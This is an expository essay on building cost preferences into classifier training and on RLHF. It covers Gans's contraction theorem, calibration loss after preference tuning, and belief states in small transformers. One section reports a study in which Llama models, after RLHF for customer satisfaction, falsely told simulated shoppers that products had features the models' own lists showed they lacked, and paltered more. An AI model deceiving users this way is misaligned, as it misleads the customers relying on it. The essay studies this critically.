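Gans uses this to derive his contraction theorem, under which embedding preferences leads to a mean-preserving contraction of beliefs. The new beliefs are less spread out than the old ones but have the same average, as when a forecaster merges equal numbers of 5% days and 35% days into 20% days.

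The proof needs only a few lines. Let Q₀ be what the network learns at t₀ and Q₁ what it learns at t₁. Each is the best choice for its own loss, so

E[H_t₁(Q₁)] + C(Q₁) ≤ E[H_t₁(Q₀)] + C(Q₀),

E[H_t₀(Q₀)] + C(Q₀) ≤ E[H_t₀(Q₁)] + C(Q₁).

Adding the two lines cancels the costs, just as they cancelled when the pneumonia networks exchanged what they had learned. What remains is

E[H_t₁(Q₁) − H_t₀(Q₁)] ≤ E[H_t₁(Q₀) − H_t₀(Q₀)].

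If Q₁ were more spread out than Q₀, the convexity of the difference would make the left side larger, which is a contradiction. So if one of the two is a contraction of the other, Q₁ must be a contraction of Q₀.

The separation theorem follows from the earlier result that more spread-out beliefs never raise a decision maker's expected loss. Training without preferences and applying them afterwards is therefore at least as good as training with them, for every decision problem that depends on the event. This includes the problem whose preferences would have been built into the training loss.

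Gans gives an example that one can solve by hand. Let H_t(q) = q − (1 − t)q², which at t = 0 is the lowest expected loss under squared error. Write μ for the average rate and x for the average of Q², which measures how spread out the beliefs are. He sets the cost of learning at (λ/2)(x − μ²)². Training then minimises

μ − (1 − t)x + (λ/2)(x − μ²)².

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x = μ² + (1 − t)/λ, up to a maximum of μ. One way to achieve this x is to use two beliefs, 0 and x/μ. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the high belief is 1 − t/2. The last column below shows the average loss for a user who makes the best possible decisions and whose loss is 1 for either kind of error.

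| Embedding t | Share of cases with belief 0 | High belief | Average loss from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one half | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | one third | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At t = 0 the network learns the truth about every case. At t = 0.5 it mixes some negative cases in with the positive ones. At t = 1 the loss is a straight line, so the network learns nothing and reports the average rate for every case. Gans chose this family of losses because it satisfies his condition, so the example shows how the mechanism works but not whether the losses engineers use satisfy that condition.

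### Where the assumptions fail

For the class-weighted log loss, the answer depends on the scale of the weights. Let w₁ be the weight on positive cases and w₀ the weight on negative ones. Gans calculates how sharply the weighted and ordinary curves bend, and the weighted one bends less when

w₀w₁ ≤ (1 − q)w₀ + qw₁.

The condition becomes w₁ ≤ 1 as q approaches 0 and w₀ ≤ 1 as q approaches 1, so it holds for all beliefs only if neither weight exceeds 1. Gans notes that if either weight exceeds 1, embedding could in principle make beliefs more informative.

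Autor and colleagues scaled their weights to keep an uninformed network's loss the same, which gave the favoured class a weight above 1 and the others weights below 1. In CIFAR-10, cats had a weight of about 9.2 and every other class about 0.09. Gans presents his theorem as an explanation of their findings, but because of this scaling, it does not prove that their networks had to learn less.

The condition also does not isolate the effect of preferences. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy it but favour neither kind of error. They halve the ordinary loss but not the cost of learning, so learning falls. Gans recognises that rescaling matters in his model and says that comparisons should hold the scale fixed. Autor and colleagues argue that a change of scale makes no difference in practice, because engineers would offset it by changing the learning rate. If they are right, it is unclear which scale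 the theorem should use.

A second assumption is that the beliefs are comparable, so that one set is a contraction of the other. This can easily fail when a network can learn only some of the distinctions between cases. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, with pneumonia rates of 0.1%, 5% and 30%, and a very limited network can give only two different scores. Which kinds of patient should get the same score?

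Under the ordinary log loss, merging the 0.1% and 5% patients is best, with an average loss of 0.283, compared with 0.312 for merging the 5% and 30% patients. When positive cases are weighted 99 and negative cases 1, merging the 5% and 30% patients is better, with a loss of 2.35 compared with 2.49. Now suppose a missed case costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, so a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being a positive case is above 1%. After ordinary training, the merged low-risk group has a chance of 2.55%, so the doctor treats everybody, at an average cost of 0.88. After weighted training, the 0.1% patients are still a separate group and the doctor can leave them untreated, which lowers the average cost to 0.58.

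No later adjustment can undo the bad merger. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls this problem grouping loss, the loss from giving the same score to cases with different chances, and notes that standard recalibration does not reduce it. Gans's theorem does not apply to the three patients because it requires one grouping to be a blurred version of the other, and neither is. Gans defends this requirement as natural when a single factor, such as the amount of data or training time, determines how much a network learns. In the pat ­ients' case, training also had to determine what the limited network learned.

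The main theorem also covers only events that either happen or don't. Gans extends it to more than two outcomes in an appendix, but he says two sets of beliefs are often impossible to rank in that case. Both of Autor and colleagues' experiments were of this kind, with many classes. The extension does not cover generating whole texts, so Gans analyses language models trained on human preferences separately. If a doctor also knows the patient's age and symptoms, the classifier's beliefs have to be more informative among patients with the same age and symptoms, not just overall.

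The proof also assumes that the cost of learning is the same for both losses, so that it cancels. If heavy weights make training noisier, as the Gauss–Markov explanation suggests, that assumption fails too, but this failure would count against embedding.

Gans proposes a way to check for contraction. The check uses the average amount by which the calibrated probabilities exceed a cutoff, counting those below it as zero. If beliefs have contracted, then at every cutoff this average should be no higher after weighted training than after unweighted training. If it is higher at some cutoffs and lower at others, contraction is the wrong description. His paper has no data, and Autor and colleagues do not report this comparison.

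### Older work on costs

For decades, researchers have argued about whether to apply costs during training or afterwards, when making the decision. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the use of costs in medical decisions back to Pauker and Kassirer. Autor and colleagues describe MetaCost, a 1999 machine-learning method by Pedro Domingos that relabels the training data with the answers that minimise expected cost and then trains again. Changing the costs therefore requires retraining. In 2001 Charles Elkan conjectured that using costs in training might make little difference compared with applying them to the decision.

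In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues compared the approaches on nine real datasets. They let costs differ from case to case, as in fraud detection, where missing a large fraudulent transaction costs more than missing a small one. Applying the costs through a decision threshold generally worked better than training with them or doing both.

Their loss functions may help explain this. One is the expected cost of a decision, with the score treated as the probability of acting. As with absolute error, the best score is 0 or 1, so the score no longer reports the predictor's belief. Their other cost-based loss is a weighted log loss. Applying a cost-based threshold to the resulting scores without recalibrating them first counts the costs twice.

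Autor and colleagues believe they are the first to show that adding costs to the training loss can worsen performance on that same loss. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part II* (2015) had earlier found a different problem in boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a strong one. One method of embedding costs in training ended up favouring the opposite class from the one intended. Another method did better in every scenario, so performance depends on how engineers embed costs as well as whether they do.

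### When training on the decision does better

Researchers who study decision-focused learning, which trains a model to minimise the cost of the decisions based on its predictions, often favour embedding costs in training. The example of the three patients shows why this can help. Statisticians would call the limited network misspecified, because no setting of its parameters could represent all three rates.

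*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fitting a model used for decisions such as how much stock to order. The first fits the probabilities by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the log loss, and then chooses the best decision under the fitted model. The second picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on past data. The paper compares their regret, the extra expected cost relative to the best possible decision. Large regrets are less likely with the second method when the model is misspecified enough, and less likely with maximum likelihood when the model is nearly right.

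*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) had reached a similar result for large samples, but there the ranking flipped as soon as the model was even slightly wrong. Since every model is slightly wrong, the newer result is more useful. A large neural network can represent a very wide range of patterns, so it may be closer to the nearly correct case, which would fit what Autor and colleagues found. But the theorems concern much simpler statistical models.

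Some other arguments against predicting first are objections to incomplete predictions. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* constructs cases in which predicting first does worse than decision-based training by an unlimited margin, and others in which it is optimal. The paper links the gap to correlations between uncertain quantities. Suppose price and demand are each equally likely to be 1 or 3 and always move together. Average revenue is 5, but multiplying the average price by the average demand gives 4. A forecaster who reports only the two averages leaves out how price and demand move together. Reporting the joint probabilities would fix this without putting anybody's costs into training.

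Even training on the decision may change a network less than expected. *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* found that networks trained only on a decision loss did not consistently reach the lowest regret. Well-tuned networks learned very similar patterns from that loss and from squared error, and differed mainly in their biases, the constants that each layer adds. Similarly, changing one constant in the last layer of the pneumonia detector is enough to inflate every score.

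Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, describe decision-focused learning methods as effective but note that they often have to solve the underlying decision problem repeatedly during training. This takes a lot of computation for large scheduling or routing problems, whereas a yes-or-no diagnosis needs only a threshold.

### Users who struggle with probabilities

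The analysis so far assumes that the user applies the right threshold without effort. Gans also considers users for whom working with probabilities takes attention. Such a user can either ignore the classifier and act on the outcome's average rate, or use the classifier, which takes attention in proportion to the information it provides about the outcome. He measures this information as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome.

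Let ΔI be the value that decisions lose through embedding, and ΔMI the amount of information that users no longer have to process. If users would consult either classifier, the embedded one is better when the price of attention exceeds

ΔI / ΔMI.

In the worked example, raising t from 0 to 0.5 increases the average loss from decisions by 0.167 and reduces the information from 1 bit to 0.46 bits. The threshold is therefore 0.167 / 0.54, or about 0.31 per bit. If attention adds more than 0.5 per bit to the user's total loss, the user ignores the fully informative classifier but still consults the embedded one until the added loss reaches about 0.73 per bit.

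The example also shows that mutual information, which measures how much a user can learn from a report, can be a poor measure of how hard the report is to use. The fully informative classifier gives only two scores, 0% and 100%, which are easy to read. But in the model it takes the most effort to process, because it reveals the most about the outcome.

Gans cites a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that people do struggle to use probabilities well. The researchers gave radiologists probabilities from an AI system and told them the probabilities were well calibrated. According to Gans, many radiologists overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Radiologists using the AI did so poorly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. This undermines the assumption that users turn good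 probabilities into good decisions, but it does not show that the radiologists would have done better with scores from a classifier trained on weighted losses, which they could have overridden just as easily.

Gans points out that a hospital can also reduce the effort more easily by training the classifier without costs and simplifying what it shows to doctors, for instance with a few risk categories or a recommendation to treat. If the embedded classifier's probabilities are a blurred version of the original ones, the hospital can blur the originals in the same way on the screen. It can then change the recommendation when its costs change, without retraining, and keep the original probabilities for anyone who wants them. Gans's case for embedding therefore depends on users being unable to change the output they get. That may be true of a doctor using a product from an outside company, but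 the company can usually change the display.

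## Language models before and after training on human preferences

Engineers who weight some errors more heavily than others in a classifier's loss know the exact weights. Chatbot developers also train human preferences into their models, but these preferences come from people's ratings of answers, and nobody can write them down as a ratio like 99 to 1.

Developers train language models in two main stages. They first use the log loss to train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then reward the model for answers that people prefer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the log loss is strictly proper, a base model does best by reporting its beliefs, but this may no longer be true once developers reward the model for pleasing people.

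### What a base model has beliefs about

A base model estimates how likely someone is to write a sentence, which can be far from how likely the sentence is to be true. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish the probabilities of a text, a response and an event, which researchers often treat as the same. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the event has a probability of 60%. But someone guessing the next toss should always guess heads, so the response "heads" should have a probability of 100%. The text "the coin landed on heads" may have a different probability from both, if writers mention heads more often than tails. Similarly, language models describe bananas as green too often, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

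The probability of a text matches the probability of the event it describes when the writer saw what happened and always reports it faithfully. A quiz with an answer key nearly meets this condition. If a base model is given several questions with correct answers and then a new question, its best prediction of the next answer is also its best estimate of which answer is correct.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, tested chatbot models on a simpler problem. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a sentence about a boy who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and looked at the probabilities it gave to the colour he grabs. GPT-4o put 99.7% on red. The true chance is 50.3%, so the model's figure is badly wrong as an estimate of that chance, although red is a fine guess because it is very slightly more likely than blue.

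Guessing doesn't explain all of their results. When a problem listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple, whatever the numbers. With white listed first, it picked the more common colour 99 times out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini almost always picked whichever colour came first. A good guesser would ignore the order. GPT-5.2 did so when the researchers ran it with its reasoning switched off, always picking the more common colour. In the original tests, none of the six models came closer to the true chances than a baseline that assigned probabilities at random. Lovering and colleagues say that much of this concentration on one answer appears after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

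### How a reward changes the probabilities

Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving the answer y to some prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. In RLHF, the reward comes from a separate model trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If training only maximised the average reward, the best model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

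Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model π has moved from the base model. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β determines the strength of the penalty for this divergence and is unrelated to the class weight β in the pneumonia study.

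*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

Since β log Z is a constant and the remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, the best possible model is π*. Mathematicians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

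As with the pneumonia weights, the effect is easiest to see in the odds. Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose a base model gives a hedged answer 60% of the time and a certain-sounding one 40% of the time, and the certain-sounding one's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.39, so the trained model gives the hedged answer about 17% of the time and the certain-sounding one about 83%.

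| β | Factor on the odds | Hedged answer | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.007% | 99.993% |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Here the base model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

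Training on human preferences changes which text the model writes without requiring new evidence about the world. In the example, the model has learned that people like answers that sound certain, but nothing about whether the answer is right.

The shift still makes the wording less informative to a reader. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy, and the base model hedges on 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Then 10% of its certain-sounding answers are to hard questions. After the same tilt with β = 0.5, the model hedges on 55% of hard questions and 1.5% of easy ones, and 31% of its certain-sounding answers are to hard questions.

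### When the base model is recoverable

Running the formula backwards gives

π₀(y) ∝ π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β).

Dividing the odds of 83 to 17 by 7.39 recovers the original odds of 40 to 60. This works if the analyst knows the reward and β, can read the model's probabilities directly, and can assume that training reached the optimum. Someone who sees only one answer per question cannot do this calculation.

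The inversion also fails wherever a probability has fallen to zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a rule that a chatbot must never swear. The rule gives every text with a swear word a probability of zero, so the original probabilities of those texts can't be recovered, although the remaining texts keep their odds relative to one another. Training without any penalty loses far more information, because only the highest-scoring answers keep a nonzero probability. With a small β, recovery is possible in principle, but somebody estimating the 0.007% in the table by sampling would need many thousands of answers to see the hedged one even once.

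Real training may not reach the optimum either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early, and a model whose training stopped early need not follow the tilting formula. Korbak and colleagues also note that the chosen network design may be unable to represent π* exactly. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction in which preference training changes a model, but it is a risky way to reconstruct a particular base model, and keeping a copy of the original is usually better.

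### Calibration before and after

GPT-4 is the best-known case of calibration getting worse after training on human preferences. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI) — pre-RLHF vs post-RLHF calibration*, OpenAI found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF degraded this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that both versions did equally well on average in multiple-choice exams, so RLHF made the model's probabilities less reliable without making its answers worse.

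The pattern has continued in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested three families of open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between the probability in each band and the share of answers that were correct. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is zero when calibration is perfect.

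| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every instruction-tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. Using the chat format, which marks text as a turn in a conversation, made calibration slightly worse still. But instruction tuning usually combines training on example conversations with training on preferences, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

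*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further on example conversations, and a version that then also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The other two, both trained with the log loss, were better calibrated.

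This was part of a study of over 650 experiments. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the idea behind the pneumonia detector's loss-calibration test to text. An overconfident base model could lower its log loss by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. Training should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict how confident it will be before it starts to write. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but they partly assume that training finds these improvements.

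The explanation also correctly predicts an exception. A model that reasons step by step through a maths problem usually can't predict which answer it will reach until it gets there, and base models that worked this way were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident. On easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

### Is lost calibration a fault?

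Wagner and Abend argue that researchers should expect tuned models to look badly calibrated. A model tuned to be accurate should always give its best answer, so its probability of giving that answer should be higher than the chance that the answer is correct.

The tilting formula supports them. Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and these are also the chances that each answer is right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A earns 0.4 more than B on average. With β = 0.1, training raises the probability of A from 70% to 99.2%, and the model's accuracy rises from 58% to 69.7%. But anyone who takes 99.2% as the model's confidence in A will be badly misled, even though nobody rewarded overconfidence.

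So poor calibration of this kind means that the model's probabilities no longer reflect its beliefs, and that it needs another way to express them. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs are worse or that its answers mislead people.

An alternative is to ask models how confident they are in an answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this, the tuned models still did worse than the base models. They then varied who appeared to have given the answer by presenting each of the four options in turn, either as the assistant's own earlier message or as part of the user's message.

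The tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". A good track record can't justify this extra confidence, because the researchers had chosen the answers and three of every four were wrong. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error for stated percentages by 0.18 on average, without retraining.

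### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The reward models may be part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, and proposed calibrating the reward models.

Another approach is to put a proper scoring rule into the reward. Suppose a model gives an answer along with a confidence c. It earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

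q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = q² − (c − q)².

The best confidence to state is c = q. Because q² increases with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and truthfully reporting 0% would score lower.

The penalty for moving away from the base model can weaken this incentive. If q is 70%, stating 70% earns only 0.0625 more reward than stating 95%. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, that difference multiplies the odds of the honest statement by only 1.13, so if the base model strongly favored stating 95%, the trained model would mostly still do so. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 518.

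Other methods correct a model's confidence after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates the tuned model using the base model, which is usually better calibrated. *DiCal* (2026) also adjusts a tuned model's confidence without changing its parameters. It warns that better calibration could lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

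### Claims and beliefs in a simulated shop

A model's confidence can be wrong without its answers being misleading, so comparing what a model has learned with what it tells people is useful. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models before and after RLHF. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speaking without caring whether what one says is true.

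They measure indifference with a Bullshit Index. Let p be the model's belief that a statement is true, and let y be 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. A model that always lied would also score near 0, because its claims would consistently oppose its beliefs, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign of the correlation. To estimate p, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about the fact and read the probability of the first token of its answer.

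The main test is a simulated online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks about a feature, such as a particular type of television screen. The assistant also has a private list of features. The researchers varied whether this list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. This gave 3,600 scenarios. A separate language model then judged what the assistant had claimed.

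They tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are small, older models, and sample answers suggest that they were already chat assistants before this round of training, so the comparison does not start from a base model. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| What the assistant's list showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
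|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three situations are equally common, we can calculate how often a claim that the product has the feature is true. Such claims were true 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards, not much better than the one-third chance a customer could assume without asking. Claims that the product lacked the feature became rarer but no less reliable, with 75% correct before RLHF and 79% after.

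The tilting formula roughly fits these numbers. If training had added the same bonus for a positive claim in all three situations, it would have multiplied the odds of that claim by the same factor each time. The actual factors are about 6 when the product had the feature, 21 when the list did not specify it, and 16 when the product lacked it. These clearly differ, and Liang and colleagues' test rejects equality between the last two. But they all suggest a large bonus for positive claims that depended only partly on whether the claim was true.

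RLHF also increased subtler ways of misleading customers. Paltering, or using true statements to give a false impression, rose by 57.8%. In a regression, each instance reduced the value of the customer's purchase by 0.89 after RLHF, compared with 0.49 before.

### Does the index measure indifference?

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still knows the truth but is less committed to reporting it. This conclusion depends on whether the first-token probability is a belief.

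Wagner and Abend's argument suggests that a model's multiple-choice answers may not measure its beliefs separately from its claims. A multiple-choice answer is also a response, so RLHF can change its probability like that of any other answer. The belief and the claim then both come from the altered model. Small models can also favour one answer regardless of the question, which would distort the measure further.

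Another problem, even if the beliefs are accurate, is that the index changes with the model's threshold for making a claim. A model whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which claims a feature whenever its belief is above 50%, has an index of 0.13. If it lowers its threshold to 5%, the index rises to 0.62, although its beliefs still determine every claim. A shop assistant like this would be reckless, but not indifferent to the truth in the way the index implies. RLHF that rewards positive claims could easily lower the threshold in this way.

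The index is even harder to interpret for the larger models. The researchers report 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they tested these models only on scenarios in which the product had a flaw. A well-informed model's beliefs would hardly vary across these scenarios, so a correlation would not be very informative. The paper's table also lists correlations of −0.48 and −0.13, which would imply indexes of 0.52 and 0.87 instead.

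The table of claims is stronger evidence. The researchers wrote the relevant facts into the assistant's instructions, so they could compare its claims with those facts without measuring any belief. After RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had a feature in 68% of the cases where its list plainly showed that it did not. It remains uncertain how many of these claims the model represented as false when it answered.

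### When preference training helps

The shop's reward was customer satisfaction, a poor stand-in for good advice. Gans asks what RLHF does with a better reward, and what happens when users want different things. His separation theorem compares beliefs with the same average, but RLHF is meant to change the average quality of a model's answers, so he uses the tilting formula instead.

If the reward for each answer equals the probability that the user finds it acceptable, tilting shifts probability from less acceptable answers to more acceptable ones. The chance that an answer meets any given standard of acceptability therefore can't fall. Gans concludes that in this case the RLHF model is at least as good as the base model for everyone who prefers more acceptable answers.

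If the reward also includes something irrelevant, strong optimisation can reverse this. Gans gives an example with three possible answers:

| Base probability | Chance of being acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rare third answer has the highest reward because it scores well on the irrelevant feature. The base model's answers are acceptable 74.3% of the time. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the third answer, and its answers are acceptable only 40% of the time.

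Between these extremes, RLHF with the same flawed reward does some good. The answers are acceptable 82% of the time at β = 0.1, 86% at β = 0.03, 78% at β = 0.01, and 55% at β = 0.005. Moderate training mostly replaces the second answer with the first. The third answer takes over only when the reward difference of 0.02 becomes large relative to β.

Gans also worries that users may disagree, or change their minds, about how to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and caution. He proves that if the best answer under the new weights differs from the best answer under the old ones, a strongly tuned model does worse than a system that waits to learn the weights and then picks the best of all possible answers.

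That ideal system would usually outperform RLHF even if the weights never changed, because a tuned model still sometimes gives an inferior answer. As β shrinks, the gap closes for the preferences used in training but not for other preferences.

A real system can sample only a limited number of answers to choose from, and Gans accepts that RLHF may be better when sampling and choosing are slow or expensive. If preferences might change, he recommends a larger β. In the example of the hedged and certain answers, a user who wants the certain answer needs an average of 2.5 samples from the base model and 1.2 after tuning with β = 0.5. For a user who wants the hedged answer, the same tuning raises the average from 1.7 samples to 5.9, and tuning with β = 0.1 raises it to nearly 15,000.

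## A small transformer that keeps information its predictions do not show

For most of the text a language model reads, nobody can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe. If researchers generate the text with a small random process, they can calculate this exactly and look for it in the network's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol, and found that the activations also separated histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

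### A process with hidden states

A hidden Markov process moves among states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The simplest example in the paper, Zero-One-Random, repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin flip. Its states are S0 (about to emit the 0), S1 (about to emit the 1) and SR (about to flip the coin).

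An observer who starts listening at a random moment doesn't know where the process is in its cycle. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state, known as a belief state, and update it with every symbol. Let b(i) be the current belief in state i, and let T(i, j) be the chance that the process, when in state i, emits the observed symbol and moves to state j. The new belief in state j is then

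b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j) / Z,

where Z is the total over all j, so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. S0 never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing. S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, so SR receives 1/3. SR emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, so S0 receives 1/6. Dividing both by their sum, 1/2, gives a belief of 1/3 in S0 and 2/3 in SR.

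Now the observer sees a 0. S0 always emits a 0, so it passes its full 1/3 to S1. SR emits a 0 half the time, so it passes half of its 2/3, which is 1/3, to S0. After rescaling, the belief is 1/2 in S0 and 1/2 in S1.

| Symbols seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
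| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Three of these beliefs give the same prediction of 50% for the next symbol, but different predictions for the symbol after it. Someone who saw only the first prediction couldn't tell the beliefs apart.

### Why a predictor might keep the difference

Suppose a predictor doesn't keep information about whether the first two symbols were 1, 0 or 0, 1, which are equally common. Its prediction of the third symbol is no worse, because that symbol is a 50% guess either way. But its average log loss on the fourth symbol can't be lower than 0.628, even given the third. A predictor that kept the information could get that loss down to 0.173. Training penalises errors on every symbol, so it rewards a network for keeping information that only becomes useful later.

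This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries a single fixed-size state from one step to the next. Shai and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, to predict as well as possible, this state must hold everything in the past that matters for the whole future. But a transformer uses attention to fetch information from earlier positions, so it could reread the old symbols instead of storing a summary.

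*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-symbol predictor can have a final internal state that is not a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training objective to address this. A small second network has to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol. If training works perfectly, the current state gives the right probabilities for the next symbol, and the current state together with any possible next symbol gives the next state. Repeating these two steps gives the right probabilities for the entire future. The current state must therefore contain everything relevant about the past, which makes it a belief state. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so researchers have to check what the resulting states contain.

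### A fractal in the activations

The transformers in the 2024 study had four layers, each producing 64 numbers per position, and read at most ten symbols. Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief for every possible input, then used linear regression as a probe to read these beliefs from the activations.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, each named after the symbol it is most likely to emit. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then has an 85% chance of emitting the symbol that matches its state. An observer who starts with equal beliefs and sees an A should be 85% confident in state A. If a B follows, the beliefs become 36% in A, 59% in B and 5% in C.

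A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol squeezes the whole triangle towards one corner, and repeating this over long sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations where the points formed nearly the same fractal.

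The pattern appeared gradually during training. It remained when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

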